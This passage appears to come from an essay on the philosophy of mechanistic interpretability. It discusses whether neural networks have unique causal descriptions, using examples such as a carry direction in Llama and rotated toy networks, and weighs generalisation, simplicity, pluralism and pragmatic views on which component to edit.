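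The hypothesis about men and women is implausible, but researchers had taken Sutter and colleagues' other main example seriously, the carried 1 from the MIB benchmark. Rotations had not reliably found it in Llama 3.1 8B, but with the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could patch "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 and change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when they deleted both directions involved, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. They could also link the carry information to changes in the answer other than 10, which suggests that the map had created the link to carrying.

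The small drop isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network sometimes take over after an ablation, and Llama may still carry a 1 in some other way.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts with a high-level model that is already correct and works out which further changes of representation would keep it correct. Researchers could use this to see how much freedom they have in choosing a representation, but they would still need a correct model to start from.

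### New inputs and simpler descriptions

Another reply is that a correct description should work on new inputs. This is a good argument against the most flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, agreement was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than where the model records their order.

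Testing on held-out examples does less to expose parasite features, which still worked on those examples. The direction that separates men from women also separates them in new sentences, so new examples of the same kind don't expose the false link. Trying a different intervention reveals more. In Llama, the supposed carry passed when the researchers patched it but failed when they deleted it.

Preferring simple descriptions, as Mach did, also helps up to a point. An eight-layer map that finds a procedure in random weights is, by any standard, too complex to be justified by its accuracy. But there is no agreed rule for how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and Méloux and colleagues point out that it would be strange to reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuits still left more than one circuit.

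Simplicity may even be a reason to choose a less accurate description. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A perfectly accurate description would include a special rule for that pair. With the simpler description, we can say that the network answers wrongly because it misrepresents the pair. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler description may sometimes explain more, for instance if the network is part of a larger system that treats such answers as errors and corrects them. That is plausible, but the equations alone don't determine which answers count as errors.

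### Accepting several descriptions

Researchers could also stop looking for a single description. Méloux and colleagues compare a network with several causal descriptions to classical mechanics, which has both a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions.

Networks C and E are related in much the same way. Anyone who knows the rotation can translate every intervention on one into an intervention on the other that has the same effect on the output. Arguing about which axes are real would be like arguing whether a room's temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit, unless one set of axes is more convenient in practice.

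The two readings of the neuron t are a different case, because they disagreed about an intervention and the AND reading was wrong. If two circuits can each compute XOR on their own, it is correct to describe each as sufficient, so the two descriptions don't compete. We can therefore accept several descriptions when they agree about every intervention they cover, or when they describe different parts of the network. When they disagree about an intervention, we can carry it out to test them.

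*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses this tolerance in a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying the interpretation. Researchers could then compare networks without agreeing on the best description of either.

### Equations, components and purposes

This gives eliminativists a new argument. A network's equations, unlike its high-level descriptions, have no rivals, and anyone can use them to work out the result of any intervention. Causal claims about components would then be optional summaries. Geiger and colleagues grant that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but look for high-level models because people can't understand the network from those facts alone.

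Geiger, Harding and Icard defend the view that explaining a network requires causal claims about its parts. They imagine scientists who can record and change every cell in a brain, roughly the access researchers already have to networks, and think these scientists would still have most of the explaining to do. They hold that explaining what a system computes means finding what makes a difference to its behaviour, so that people can say what would happen if things were different and, at least in principle, control the system. They acknowledge that some philosophers, including Piccinini, Rusanen and Lappi, deny that computational explanations are causal.

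On their account, a component represents something only if it contains information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the component could misrepresent it. The directions that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama contain information about whether a sum needs a carry, but the model hardly seems to use them for adding.

On a third view, people's goals determine which causal claims are worth making. Méloux and colleagues call this a pragmatic stance and trace it partly to van Fraassen. They apply it to the dispute over idle pathways between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues replied that the patched directions still let people predict and control the model. Both sides can be right if they want the directions for different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more generally that progress in this field often depends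 on handling concepts such as explanation and representation carefully.

### Which part to change

Suppose an engineer wants to remove an unwanted behaviour from a network without changing anything else. In an adding network, that behaviour might be including z in the sum. Networks C and D compute the same function, so a description of that function doesn't show which part to change. Deleting q in C leaves x + y, but deleting q in D removes y as well as z.

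In E, deleting h₁ makes the output 0 and deleting h₂ does nothing. But the engineer can set half the difference between the neurons to 0, which makes both equal x + y. So the same change repairs C and E if the engineer can edit directions, but deleting a neuron repairs only C. The choice between two equally correct descriptions then depends on the available tools.

An eliminativist can get all these answers from the equations, and for networks this small that is the best method. In a larger network, it is hard to know what to try. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so an engineer could delete about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets of heads. The equations determine the effect of each deletion on any input, but nobody could calculate all the effects.

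The eliminativist can do better by letting a training program adjust the weights until the behaviour stops. This requires no claims about what any component does. The experiments on editing facts offer some support, since knowing where a model seemed to store a fact hardly helped to predict whether an edit would work. But training can check only the examples somebody supplies, while the requirement to leave all other behaviour unchanged covers countless other inputs. If the engineer knows that a component only adds z, they have a reason to expect that deleting it will be safe on untested inputs.

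That reason is only as good as the causal claim behind it. If the engineer wanted to stop Llama from carrying, the patching results would point to the two directions that Sutter and colleagues found, but deleting them would have almost no effect. Someone who wanted to lower an answer by 10 could use the same directions. The pragmatic view explains why these two people need different claims about the directions. But their purposes don't affect whether the claims are true, since deleting the directions lowers the model's performance by 0.3 percentage points in either case.

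An engineer can also need several correct descriptions to remove a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour needs neuron a and either b or c. Then a and b form one circuit that is enough to produce it, and a and c form another. Deleting a stops the behaviour, but if a also does something useful, the engineer has to delete both b and c instead. An engineer who found only the first circuit, and deleted b to spare a, would see no change because a and c would still produce the behaviour.
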